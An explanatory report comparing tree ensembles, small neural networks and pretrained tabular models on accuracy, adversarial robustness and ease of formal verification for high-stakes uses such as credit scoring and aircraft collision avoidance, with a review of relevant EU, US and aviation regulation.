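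For an important decision, the developer should fix the number format and the order of summation, turn off any automatic rearrangement of the trees, and record the software version with the proof. The verifier should then prove the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error. If an input passes without the margin but fails with it, the developer can add the leaf values in double precision and rerun the check with a verifier at least as precise. Double precision makes the necessary margin about 500 million times smaller.

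## Accuracy and robustness of trees and networks on tabular data

A developer who picks a tree ensemble because it is easier to verify may give up accuracy, robustness or both. A few years ago, accuracy was hardly a concern. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found that trees were still more accurate than neural networks on medium-sized tables, even without counting the networks' longer training time.

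### Ordinary networks catch up

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a benchmark that they keep updating. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies by hand and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training rows. The datasets they dropped included duplicates, tables made from images, and tasks that no one would face in practice.

TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means a model should win 91% of its comparisons with the other model. CatBoost came first when developers tried many settings for each model and kept the best. Averaging several tuned versions of the same model changed the order, making the top three TabM (a neural network), LightGBM (boosted trees) and RealMLP (a neural network).

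Erickson and colleagues call the choice between trees and deep learning a "false dichotomy", because a combination of both beats either one. The choice still matters for verification, because a proof about a combined model would need a verifier that handles trees and networks together.

### Pretrained models take the lead

The larger change came from pretrained tabular models, also called tabular foundation models. The best known is the TabPFN series from Prior Labs. Its developers train one large network on a huge number of synthetic tables. A user gives this network a labelled table and a new row, and it predicts the row's label without further training.

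The table below shows results from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's report on its September 2026 model. The other models are tuned and averaged versions. Elo ratings are comparable only within a column. The last column estimates the average share of a model's error that switching to the best model for each dataset would remove.

| Model | Elo, all 51 tables | Elo, 36 tables up to 10,000 rows | Elo, 15 tables of 10,000–100,000 rows | Avoidable error, all tables |
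|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 1,796 | 2,293 | 7.0% |
| RealMLP (network) | 1,474 | 1,455 | 1,608 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM (trees) | 1,404 | 1,372 | 1,572 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost (trees) | 1,394 | 1,349 | 1,600 | 16.1% |
| XGBoost (trees) | 1,352 | 1,311 | 1,534 | 17.1% |

Choosing trees over an ordinary network loses little accuracy. RealMLP leads LightGBM by 70 points, so it should win about 60% of their comparisons, and it is practically level with CatBoost on the 15 larger tables.

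Choosing trees over TabPFN-3.5 gives up more accuracy, since the pretrained model should beat LightGBM about 93% of the time. Its wins are usually modest, though, and whether they matter depends on the decision. For yes-or-no tasks, TabArena measures the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If that chance is 90%, the error is 10%, and removing 16.4% of the error raises the chance to about 91.6%.

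Prior Labs produced these figures itself, but *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which presents a competing model, reports similar results. In that paper, the older TabPFN-3 leads LightGBM by 246 points, compared with 227 in Prior Labs' table.

The ratings are less informative about models that would be practical to verify. TabArena trains eight copies of each conventional model on overlapping parts of the data and averages their predictions, and the tuned versions in the table also average over several settings. Most tree verifiers expect the output to depend on a single sum of leaf values, but a boosted classifier converts each copy's sum into a probability before the averaging. One small ensemble would be easier to verify and probably less accurate, but the leaderboard doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost.

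### Tables where pretrained models fall behind

TabArena covers only tasks where a random split into training and test rows makes sense. This excludes many important uses, such as a hospital applying a model trained on other hospitals' patients or a bank predicting future defaults from past loans.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets that include such cases, with 100 to a million training rows. Pretrained models were significantly better than all others on half of the datasets, matched the best conventional model on another 20%, and clearly lost on 42 datasets. After controlling for other dataset properties, the only predictors of a poor result for pretrained models were more than 100,000 training rows and test rows from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital.

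Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs or helped develop other models in the test, and the limit of 25 settings per conventional model may have hurt those models' performance. Both facts could have favored the pretrained models, which makes the results where the pretrained models lost more convincing.

TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed these gaps. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional models at predicting for new groups and later time periods. When larger tables are included, tuned networks still do best on both kinds of task. Trees therefore no longer have a clear lead in any of these broad categories, although they can still do best on particular tables.

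*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found that XGBoost outscored TabPFN-3 on two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC (0.819 to 0.792) and eICU (0.792 to 0.759), but trailed it on smaller tables about diabetes and heart disease. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) likewise found XGBoost highly competitive on emergency and critical care data but "no longer universally dominant".

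A developer would have to compare the candidate models on the specific table, because general rules go out of date quickly. For example, the blog post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* recommends boosted trees for two-class tables with more than 44,000 rows, but that advice is based on an earlier generation of pretrained models.

### Why a pretrained model is hard to verify

A trained tree ensemble takes one row and returns a prediction. A pretrained model also takes the whole training table $D$ as input, so its prediction for a row $x$ is $F(x, D)$. A robustness proof at $x$ would have to show that

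$$\text{class } F(x', D) = \text{class } F(x, D) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

If the training table stays fixed, a verifier can treat it as a constant. TabPFN-3.5 can process the training rows once and store the results, which a verifier could use as its starting point. The verifier would still have to analyze how the model processes each new row. The model is a transformer with 220 million parameters that uses an operation called attention to combine information from the training rows with the new row. By default, it also averages eight predictions, each from a rearranged copy of the table.

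Verifiers already struggle with the transformers in the yearly competition, which are thousands of times smaller than TabPFN-3.5. The model also passes each value through sine and cosine functions, which are harder to bound than a ReLU, and ranks each value among the training values in the same column. This rank jumps whenever the new value passes a training value, much as a tree's output can jump at a split threshold. A column with 50,000 distinct values can therefore create 50,000 jumps for the verifier to handle.

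Any such proof would apply to only one table. When a bank adds last month's loans to the table, the function changes, even though the network's weights stay the same. A tree ensemble also needs a new proof after retraining, but retraining at least produces a new model file.

Proofs become harder still if the training table may contain errors. If a model predicted house prices as a weighted sum of past sale prices, with fixed weights, a verifier could use those weights to bound the effect of a few wrong prices. *The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) showed that five public pretrained models don't work this way. In these models, changing one label alters how much the other labels count. An unusually high price, for example, might count for more if nearby houses also sold for high prices. The paper calls its tests "certificates", but they examine only how the models use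 labels and don't prove robustness.

Nobody seems to have published a formal verifier for a pretrained tabular model. Outsiders couldn't verify TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, the most accurate version of Prior Labs' TabPFN model, because the company keeps that version's workings secret. The weights of the standard version are public, but production use requires a commercial licence.

### Turning a pretrained model into trees

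A developer could use the pretrained model as a teacher and deploy a simpler model. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a tool that takes a training table and produces either a small network or a tree ensemble that performs almost as well as TabPFN on that table. The resulting model takes a single row as input, so existing verifiers could in principle check it. Prior Labs suggests the tool for settings where regulation makes it hard to change the type of model.

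The proof would cover only the student, which can disagree with its teacher on some rows. The student might also be too large to verify. Prior Labs promotes these students as fast and light on memory, but fast prediction is only weak evidence that verification would be fast. The tool is also proprietary. *TabDistill* (2025) is a published alternative for very small training sets, but its students are neural networks.

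Jain and colleagues also distilled neural control policies into tree models, which were usually much faster to verify than the original networks. Distilling TabPFN in the same way would show how much of its accuracy an ensemble keeps when it is small enough for Veritas to verify, but no one appears to have done this.

### Easy to verify doesn't mean robust

A model can be quick to verify and still be fragile. Veritas was fast on the higgs data, for example, but the model there had a tiny average robustness radius. A network might be more robust than that model, yet its verifier might fail to prove it.

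The fairest comparison would measure the verified accuracy of trees and networks on the same dataset, with the same allowed changes to the inputs. No published study seems to have done this for ordinary tabular data. Studies of both trees and networks use the higgs dataset, but Murray's network results use Euclidean distance and the tree results use the L-infinity norm.

The remaining evidence comes from attacks. In the most useful study, by Djilani and colleagues, the random forest came second to the network STG on two of the three tables. But the trees faced only the second stage of the attack, a genetic search, because the first stage relies on gradients.

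A further experiment shows how much this can matter. The researchers took altered loan records that they had built to fool one model and tried them on the others:

| Loan model | Correct after a direct attack | Correct on records built to fool the network VIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| XGBoost | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| STG | 52.6% | 62.1% |

The direct attack had made the random forest look about four times as robust as it was, and the forest placed second on the loan data because that attack was weak. On the phishing data, no borrowed records did better than the direct attack against either tree model. Raising the number of search rounds from 50 to 200 on the same data cut the pretrained models' accuracy under attack by more than half. All these figures are only upper limits on robustness.

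Training affects robustness at least as much as the type of model. On the loan data, Djilani and colleagues raised a pretrained model's accuracy under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% by replacing rows of its training table with altered copies, without changing its weights. STG reached 81.5% after training on altered records.

That last figure needs care because the study counts only inputs from the class under attack, and a model that assigned every input to that class would score 100%. Ordinary STG classified 66.0% of these inputs correctly with no attack, so the retrained version must assign more inputs to that class in general.

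An attack can also treat all models alike by using only their predicted labels. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack and tests it on both trees and networks. But it measures the size of a change by how important each feature is to the model under attack. The same change to an applicant's income can then count as large for one model and small for another, so the success rates don't show which model is more robust.

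The evidence on relative robustness is limited. It comes mainly from one strong attack on three tabular datasets, with models from 2025 or earlier, and gives no general reason to expect either trees or networks to be more robust.

### Where trees are a realistic option

Tree ensembles aren't competitive with neural networks on images, audio or free text. Researchers often test tree verifiers on handwritten digits, but few people would deploy a tree ensemble to read them. TabArena leaves such datasets out for this reason.

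Some tables contain a column of text or images, such as a doctor's notes. A common solution is to have a neural network turn each entry into a list of numbers, which become ordinary columns that a tree ensemble can use. A proof about the trees then covers small changes to those numbers, but not a change of wording, because one different word could shift many of the numbers at once. Proving anything about the text would require verifying the network too.

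Choosing between trees and networks is therefore realistic mainly for ordinary tables and for sensor or control data with few inputs. For control, the experiments on aircraft collision avoidance and planning suggest that trees can perform nearly as well as the networks used to train them.

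## Is easier verification a reason to choose trees for high-stakes decisions?

The argument for choosing tree ensembles because they are easier to verify has five premises:

1. High-stakes decisions call for guarantees that testing can't give.
2. Developers can write down the properties that matter as formulas.
3. Verifiers can prove these properties for tree ensembles of useful size, but not for comparable neural networks.
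4. Choosing trees costs little accuracy.
5. The proofs hold for the software that makes the decisions.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani make this kind of case for safety-critical systems. They expect engineers to trace a safety requirement to a pattern of inputs and outputs, prove that the model follows the pattern, and use the proof as one part of a safety argument. They want a guarantee that certain errors never happen, or at least a clear sign that none is available. They consider probabilistic guarantees plausible for questions they don't count as safety-critical, such as fairness between individuals.

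### How far testing can go

Testing provides a probabilistic guarantee if the test cases come from the same source as the cases the model will handle. If a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that is about 30 failures at most, and staff may be able to correct some of them on appeal.

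Aviation needs much lower failure rates. Designers of large aircraft generally have to show that a catastrophic failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Simulated flights are faster, but the guarantee depends on how well the simulator reproduces real encounters.

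The formula also fails when an attacker is looking for weaknesses, because the attacker can choose inputs that random tests almost never include. Proof is therefore most needed where one failure could be catastrophic or where attackers are likely. Many decisions about loans, benefits or medical appointments are high-stakes for the person concerned but fit neither description.

### Harm that a proof doesn't cover

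A model can have every proof its developer wanted and still do serious harm if it learned from the wrong labels. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from US health care. The algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Less money went to the care of Black patients than to that of equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A verifier would have confirmed at once that race alone never changed the score, because race wasn't an input, but the harm came from using cost as a stand-in for illness.

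The population can also change after training. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 5% chance of default for certain applicants, but after a recession 12% of such applicants default. Every proof about the model still holds because the model computes the same function, but its predictions for these applicants are now far too low.

People can also use a good model for the wrong purpose. For example, a bank might approve mortgages with a model built to set small credit-card limits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even "a fundamentally sound model" can be very risky if a bank misapplies it.

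These examples show that a proof isn't enough, though it can still be useful. If bad labels are the most likely source of harm, a developer with limited time should check the labels before verifying the model. Fast verification is more valuable when the population changes, because each retrained model needs a new proof. If a lender retrains its model every month, a check that takes three weeks would be out of date about a week after it finished.

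### Writing down what matters

Nobody can write a formula for "approve the people who will repay", because whether they will repay is what the model has to predict. Developers write rules that any good model should satisfy, but some bad models satisfy them too. For example, a model that refuses every applicant is useless, but it passes three such checks: its answer never changes after a small change to the input, its score never falls as income rises, and it treats men and women alike.

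Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write that robustness and a plausible output range generally don't ensure safety on their own, and that safety engineers usually define richer requirements. But these are harder to get right. For example, a reasonable-sounding requirement that a higher income never count against a loan applicant would rule out a lender's policy of referring unusually high incomes to staff in case they are typing errors.

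Incomplete rules can still expose real faults. Kumar found mistakes in the earthquake model with only four rules, and Chandra and colleagues found a jump in predicted cancer risk that three oncologists confirmed as an anomaly. Verification can also help to uncover bad labels, which no proof about the model covers. Devos and colleagues found a quirk in how people had labelled the football data after Veritas returned shots from the corner flag as likely goals. The developer can confirm a violation by running the model, without trusting the verifier.

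Finding violations is a good reason to use a verifier, but a weaker reason to choose trees, because attack programs find plenty of violations in neural networks and a counterexample is equally useful for either kind of model. Trees have an advantage when the developer needs to know that no violations remain, or how much of the input space the violations fill. That knowledge matters after a repair, since retraining on corrected examples doesn't guarantee that the new model follows the rules, as the collision avoidance ensembles showed.

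### Small networks and the price of a proof

The best current tools handle small networks well, so the claim that comparable networks cannot be verified is too strong. This supports the alternative position that a developer who needs proofs should train a small network and verify it.

The claim is stronger when verification takes thousands of linked checks, as it did for the policies that Jain and colleagues verified. In such cases, a small network may not be accurate enough, and a larger one may be too slow to verify.

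The price in accuracy depends on the alternative. It is low if the alternative is an ordinary network, but often higher if it is a large pretrained model. To decide whether the price is worth paying, suppose trees get an extra share $a$ of decisions wrong, and each of these errors does harm $c_a$ on average. Suppose also that the other model breaks some rule on a share $v$ of real inputs, with harm $c_v$ each time, and that the trees provably never break it. If violations count separately from ordinary errors, trees do less harm overall when

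$$v\,c_v > a\,c_a$$

A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year would make 500 more wrong decisions if it used trees that were half a percentage point less accurate than a neural network. If the network would break the rule that the trees are proven to follow for one applicant in 100,000, choosing trees prevents one violation a year. That violation would have to be 500 times as harmful as an ordinary wrong decision to justify the choice. This is unlikely for a loan but plausible for a mid-air collision. An attacker can make violations much more common, which strengthens the case for trees.

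In practice, the developer doesn't know $v$ for a model that no one can verify. One benefit of the proof is that it removes this uncertainty, and a cautious developer may reasonably give something up for that.

Trees have an advantage in deployed software because their rounding errors are easier to bound. But a proof covers only what happens after the model receives its inputs. If an earlier program mistakes a monthly income for a yearly one, verification doesn't protect either kind of model from that error.

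### Building the guarantee in

A developer can train a model so that some violations are impossible, instead of trying to prove afterward that they don't occur. For example, XGBoost has a training option that prevents the output from falling as a chosen feature rises.

Suppose a tree first tests whether income is below 30,000 and gives a provisional value of −1 to people below that level and 2 to everyone else. The program accepts this test because the value rises with income. It then requires every later leaf to have a value of at most 0.5, the midpoint, for people below 30,000 and at least 0.5 for the others. Further tests on age or employment therefore can't make someone lose points by crossing 30,000. Because the same rule applies to every other test on income, no tree's output falls as income rises, and neither does the sum.

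This replaces a search over two copies of the whole ensemble with a simple restriction during training. It also rules out glitches in the output as income varies, but it doesn't limit the size of the output's jumps, so a small change in income can still change a decision.

Networks can also guarantee that their output never falls as an input rises, but this takes more care. A ReLU network with no negative weights has this guarantee, but the slope of its output can only increase, so it couldn't learn that an extra 10,000 euros matters less to someone who already earns a lot. Other network designs avoid this restriction. For trees, the guarantee is a standard setting, which is a practical reason to prefer them that doesn't depend on verifiers.

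A developer can also enforce a property with code outside the model. In Kumar's case, one line could return "no spreading" whenever groundwater lies deeper than 5 metres, whatever the model predicts. In the collision avoidance system, the program could choose the model's preferred advisory from those that a property permits. This works equally well for trees, networks and pretrained models. It weakens the case for trees because the properties that are easiest to write down are often the easiest to enforce this way.

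Outside rules have limits too. They can make the output change suddenly at the border of the region they cover. They also can't easily enforce a property that compares two inputs, such as equal treatment of two similar applicants, because the program normally processes one input at a time.

The simplest option is a single tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe work by Bastani and colleagues, who trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, extracted a decision tree from it and verified the tree within seconds using a general-purpose solver. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani doubt that a single tree is enough for harder problems, so they turned to ensembles.

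### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that people affected by an important decision, and those responsible for it, should be able to follow how the model actually produced its output. She says a separate explanation of a complicated model is a poor substitute because it must sometimes differ from the model, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

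Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, and which *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* cites as an example of racial bias. A short list of rules predicted new arrests about as accurately. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- is male and aged 18 to 20
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
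- has more than three prior offences

A reader can see without a verifier that this model can treat a man and a woman of 19 differently, and that it predicts arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. Reading a model can reveal problems that a proof would miss because nobody thought to check for them.

This argument counts against large tree ensembles as much as against networks. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe tree ensembles as less opaque than other models. That is true of each tree, but no one can read the roughly 200,000 leaves in each of their collision avoidance ensembles. Rudin classes random forests and boosted trees, like deep networks, as complex models, and says they often do no better than simple ones on tables with meaningful columns.

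Developers have to check, for each dataset, whether a short list of rules is nearly as accurate as an ensemble. If it is, the case for the list is strong, because it is easier both to verify and to question. If it is much less accurate, they have to choose between a model that people can read and one that gets more decisions right. Verification makes the more accurate model safer to use, but a rejected applicant still wouldn't know the reason for the decision.

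### What regulators ask for

None of the main rules for credit or aviation requires a formal proof. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but not formal verification. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

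Technical standards may eventually make the requirement more specific. Under the Act, a system is presumed to comply if it follows the EU's official standards. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, so it isn't yet clear how much a proof will count towards compliance. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

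In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It recommends examining a model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it in use. A proof could serve as evidence about the design, although the guidance doesn't mention proofs. The Federal Reserve also counts complexity as a source of risk, which gives banks some reason to prefer simpler models. The OCC, another US bank regulator, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

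Aviation comes closest to giving credit for formal proof. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that guidelines for aircraft software already describe how to use formal methods, although it can be hard to show that a complicated verification tool is itself trustworthy. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a study of machine learning by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can help meet some of EASA's key certification objectives, including those on robustness and intended behaviour. Its test case was a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. The study recommended no particular tool and found that the methods still had to scale better.

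EASA has not made this a requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the agency sets objectives for developers, but that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use. EASA's first proposed AI rules, written in response to the AI Act, are also unfinished. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that public comments had closed in March and the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

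A developer therefore has to justify choosing trees by what proofs would achieve in the particular case, not by saying that regulators demand them.

### A credit-scoring model

Suppose a lender wants to predict defaults using a dataset of past loans with about 30 columns. It is considering boosted trees, a small ReLU network and a large pretrained model. The table lists what the lender might require and how it could get a guarantee for each model.

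| Requirement | Boosted trees | Small network | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher income never lowers the score | Standard training option | Special network design, or a search over two copies | No published verifier |
| Sex alone never changes the decision | Leave the column out | Leave the column out | Leave the column out |
| Changing sex and a linked column, such as "husband" or "wife", never changes the decision | MILP search over two copies, or leave both columns out | Search over two copies, which may not finish, or leave both columns out | Leave both columns out |
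| Rounding doesn't change a given applicant's decision | Usually provable within seconds | Usually provable within seconds | No published verifier |
| Predicted default rates match real ones in every group | Not provable, only measurable | Not provable, only measurable | Not provable, only measurable |

Leaving out a column works for every model, but it does nothing about proxies. No one can prove that a model meets the last requirement, which may matter most to applicants, because it depends on what borrowers do after they receive the money. The lender also has repayment records only for people it approved, so it may know little about how those it used to reject would have repaid.

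Boosted trees with built-in income rules are a sensible default for this lender. They are usually about as accurate as an ordinary network, and a standard training option provides the most useful global guarantee. Fast verification is a secondary reason to choose them, though it matters more if the lender retrains often or expects applicants to misstate their details.

Before settling on them, the lender should test all the candidates on loans that are more recent than the training data. Three results could change the decision:

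- **A short scorecard or a single small tree is almost as accurate.** The lender should then use that instead, as Rudin recommends. US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and a simple model makes those reasons easy to find.
- **The pretrained model is clearly more accurate.** If it gets 500 more decisions right each year, it probably prevents more harm than a proof would. The lender could add outside rules for the worst foreseeable errors and have staff review borderline cases. It could also train a tree ensemble to imitate the pretrained model and check how much accuracy remains.
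- **Fraud is common and costly.** Violations then matter more, because applicants look for them. The lender should give more weight to proofs about the fields that applicants can change, even at some cost in accuracy.

### An aircraft collision avoidance controller

ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance prototype, is a more natural case for proof, since one wrong advisory could be fatal. EASA also chose it as a test case in a research project on approving machine learning for aircraft. The choice is between its 45 small networks and 45 boosted ensembles, one to replace each network.

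| Requirement | Boosted trees | Small networks |
|---|---|---|
| In certain situations, the system gives only permitted advisories | Provable, in seconds to about ten minutes | Provable, usually within two minutes on faster hardware |
| Small sensor errors don't change the advisory in a given situation | Provable | Provable |
| Rounding can't invalidate the proof | Simple bound on the final sum | Bound needed for every layer |
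| The aircraft never come dangerously close | Needs a model of how both aircraft move | Needs a model of how both aircraft move |

Checking single advisories can't show that a controller meets the last requirement, which is the one passengers care about. For example, a controller could alternate between "weak left" and "weak right" every second. Each advisory might be permitted in its situation, yet the aircraft would continue almost straight ahead. A full check has to follow the whole sequence of advisories, along with each aircraft's movements and response delay.

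Researchers have done this kind of check for both types of model in simpler settings. Jain and colleagues checked tree policies step by step for planning tasks and a small robot. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe work by Ivanov and colleagues, who converted neural controllers with smooth activation functions into a form that existing tools for physical systems could verify. Neither result shows which type of model would be easier to verify for two real aircraft.

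On present evidence, the small networks are the better choice. The model is meant to compress a very large table, and in single precision all 45 networks would take up about 2.3 megabytes, compared with about 180 megabytes for the ensembles' leaf values. The networks are also quick to verify, and several independent teams maintain suitable tools, which makes it easier to confirm a proof with a second verifier.

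The published networks would still not be ready to fly, because they break some of the ten properties. The developer could enforce most of these properties with rules outside the networks, then verify the networks and rules together. The developer would also have to simulate encounters that the proofs leave out, such as those where a pilot responds late or a sensor fails completely.

This choice is less certain than the one for credit scoring, because trees trained directly on the original table might need far fewer leaves. The developer should also switch to trees if the check of whole encounters finishes for an ensemble but not for the networks, as happened with some of Jain's planning policies. Because a single wrong move by the controller can kill, a completed check would justify a larger model and some loss of accuracy, as long as it covers the dangers that matter.
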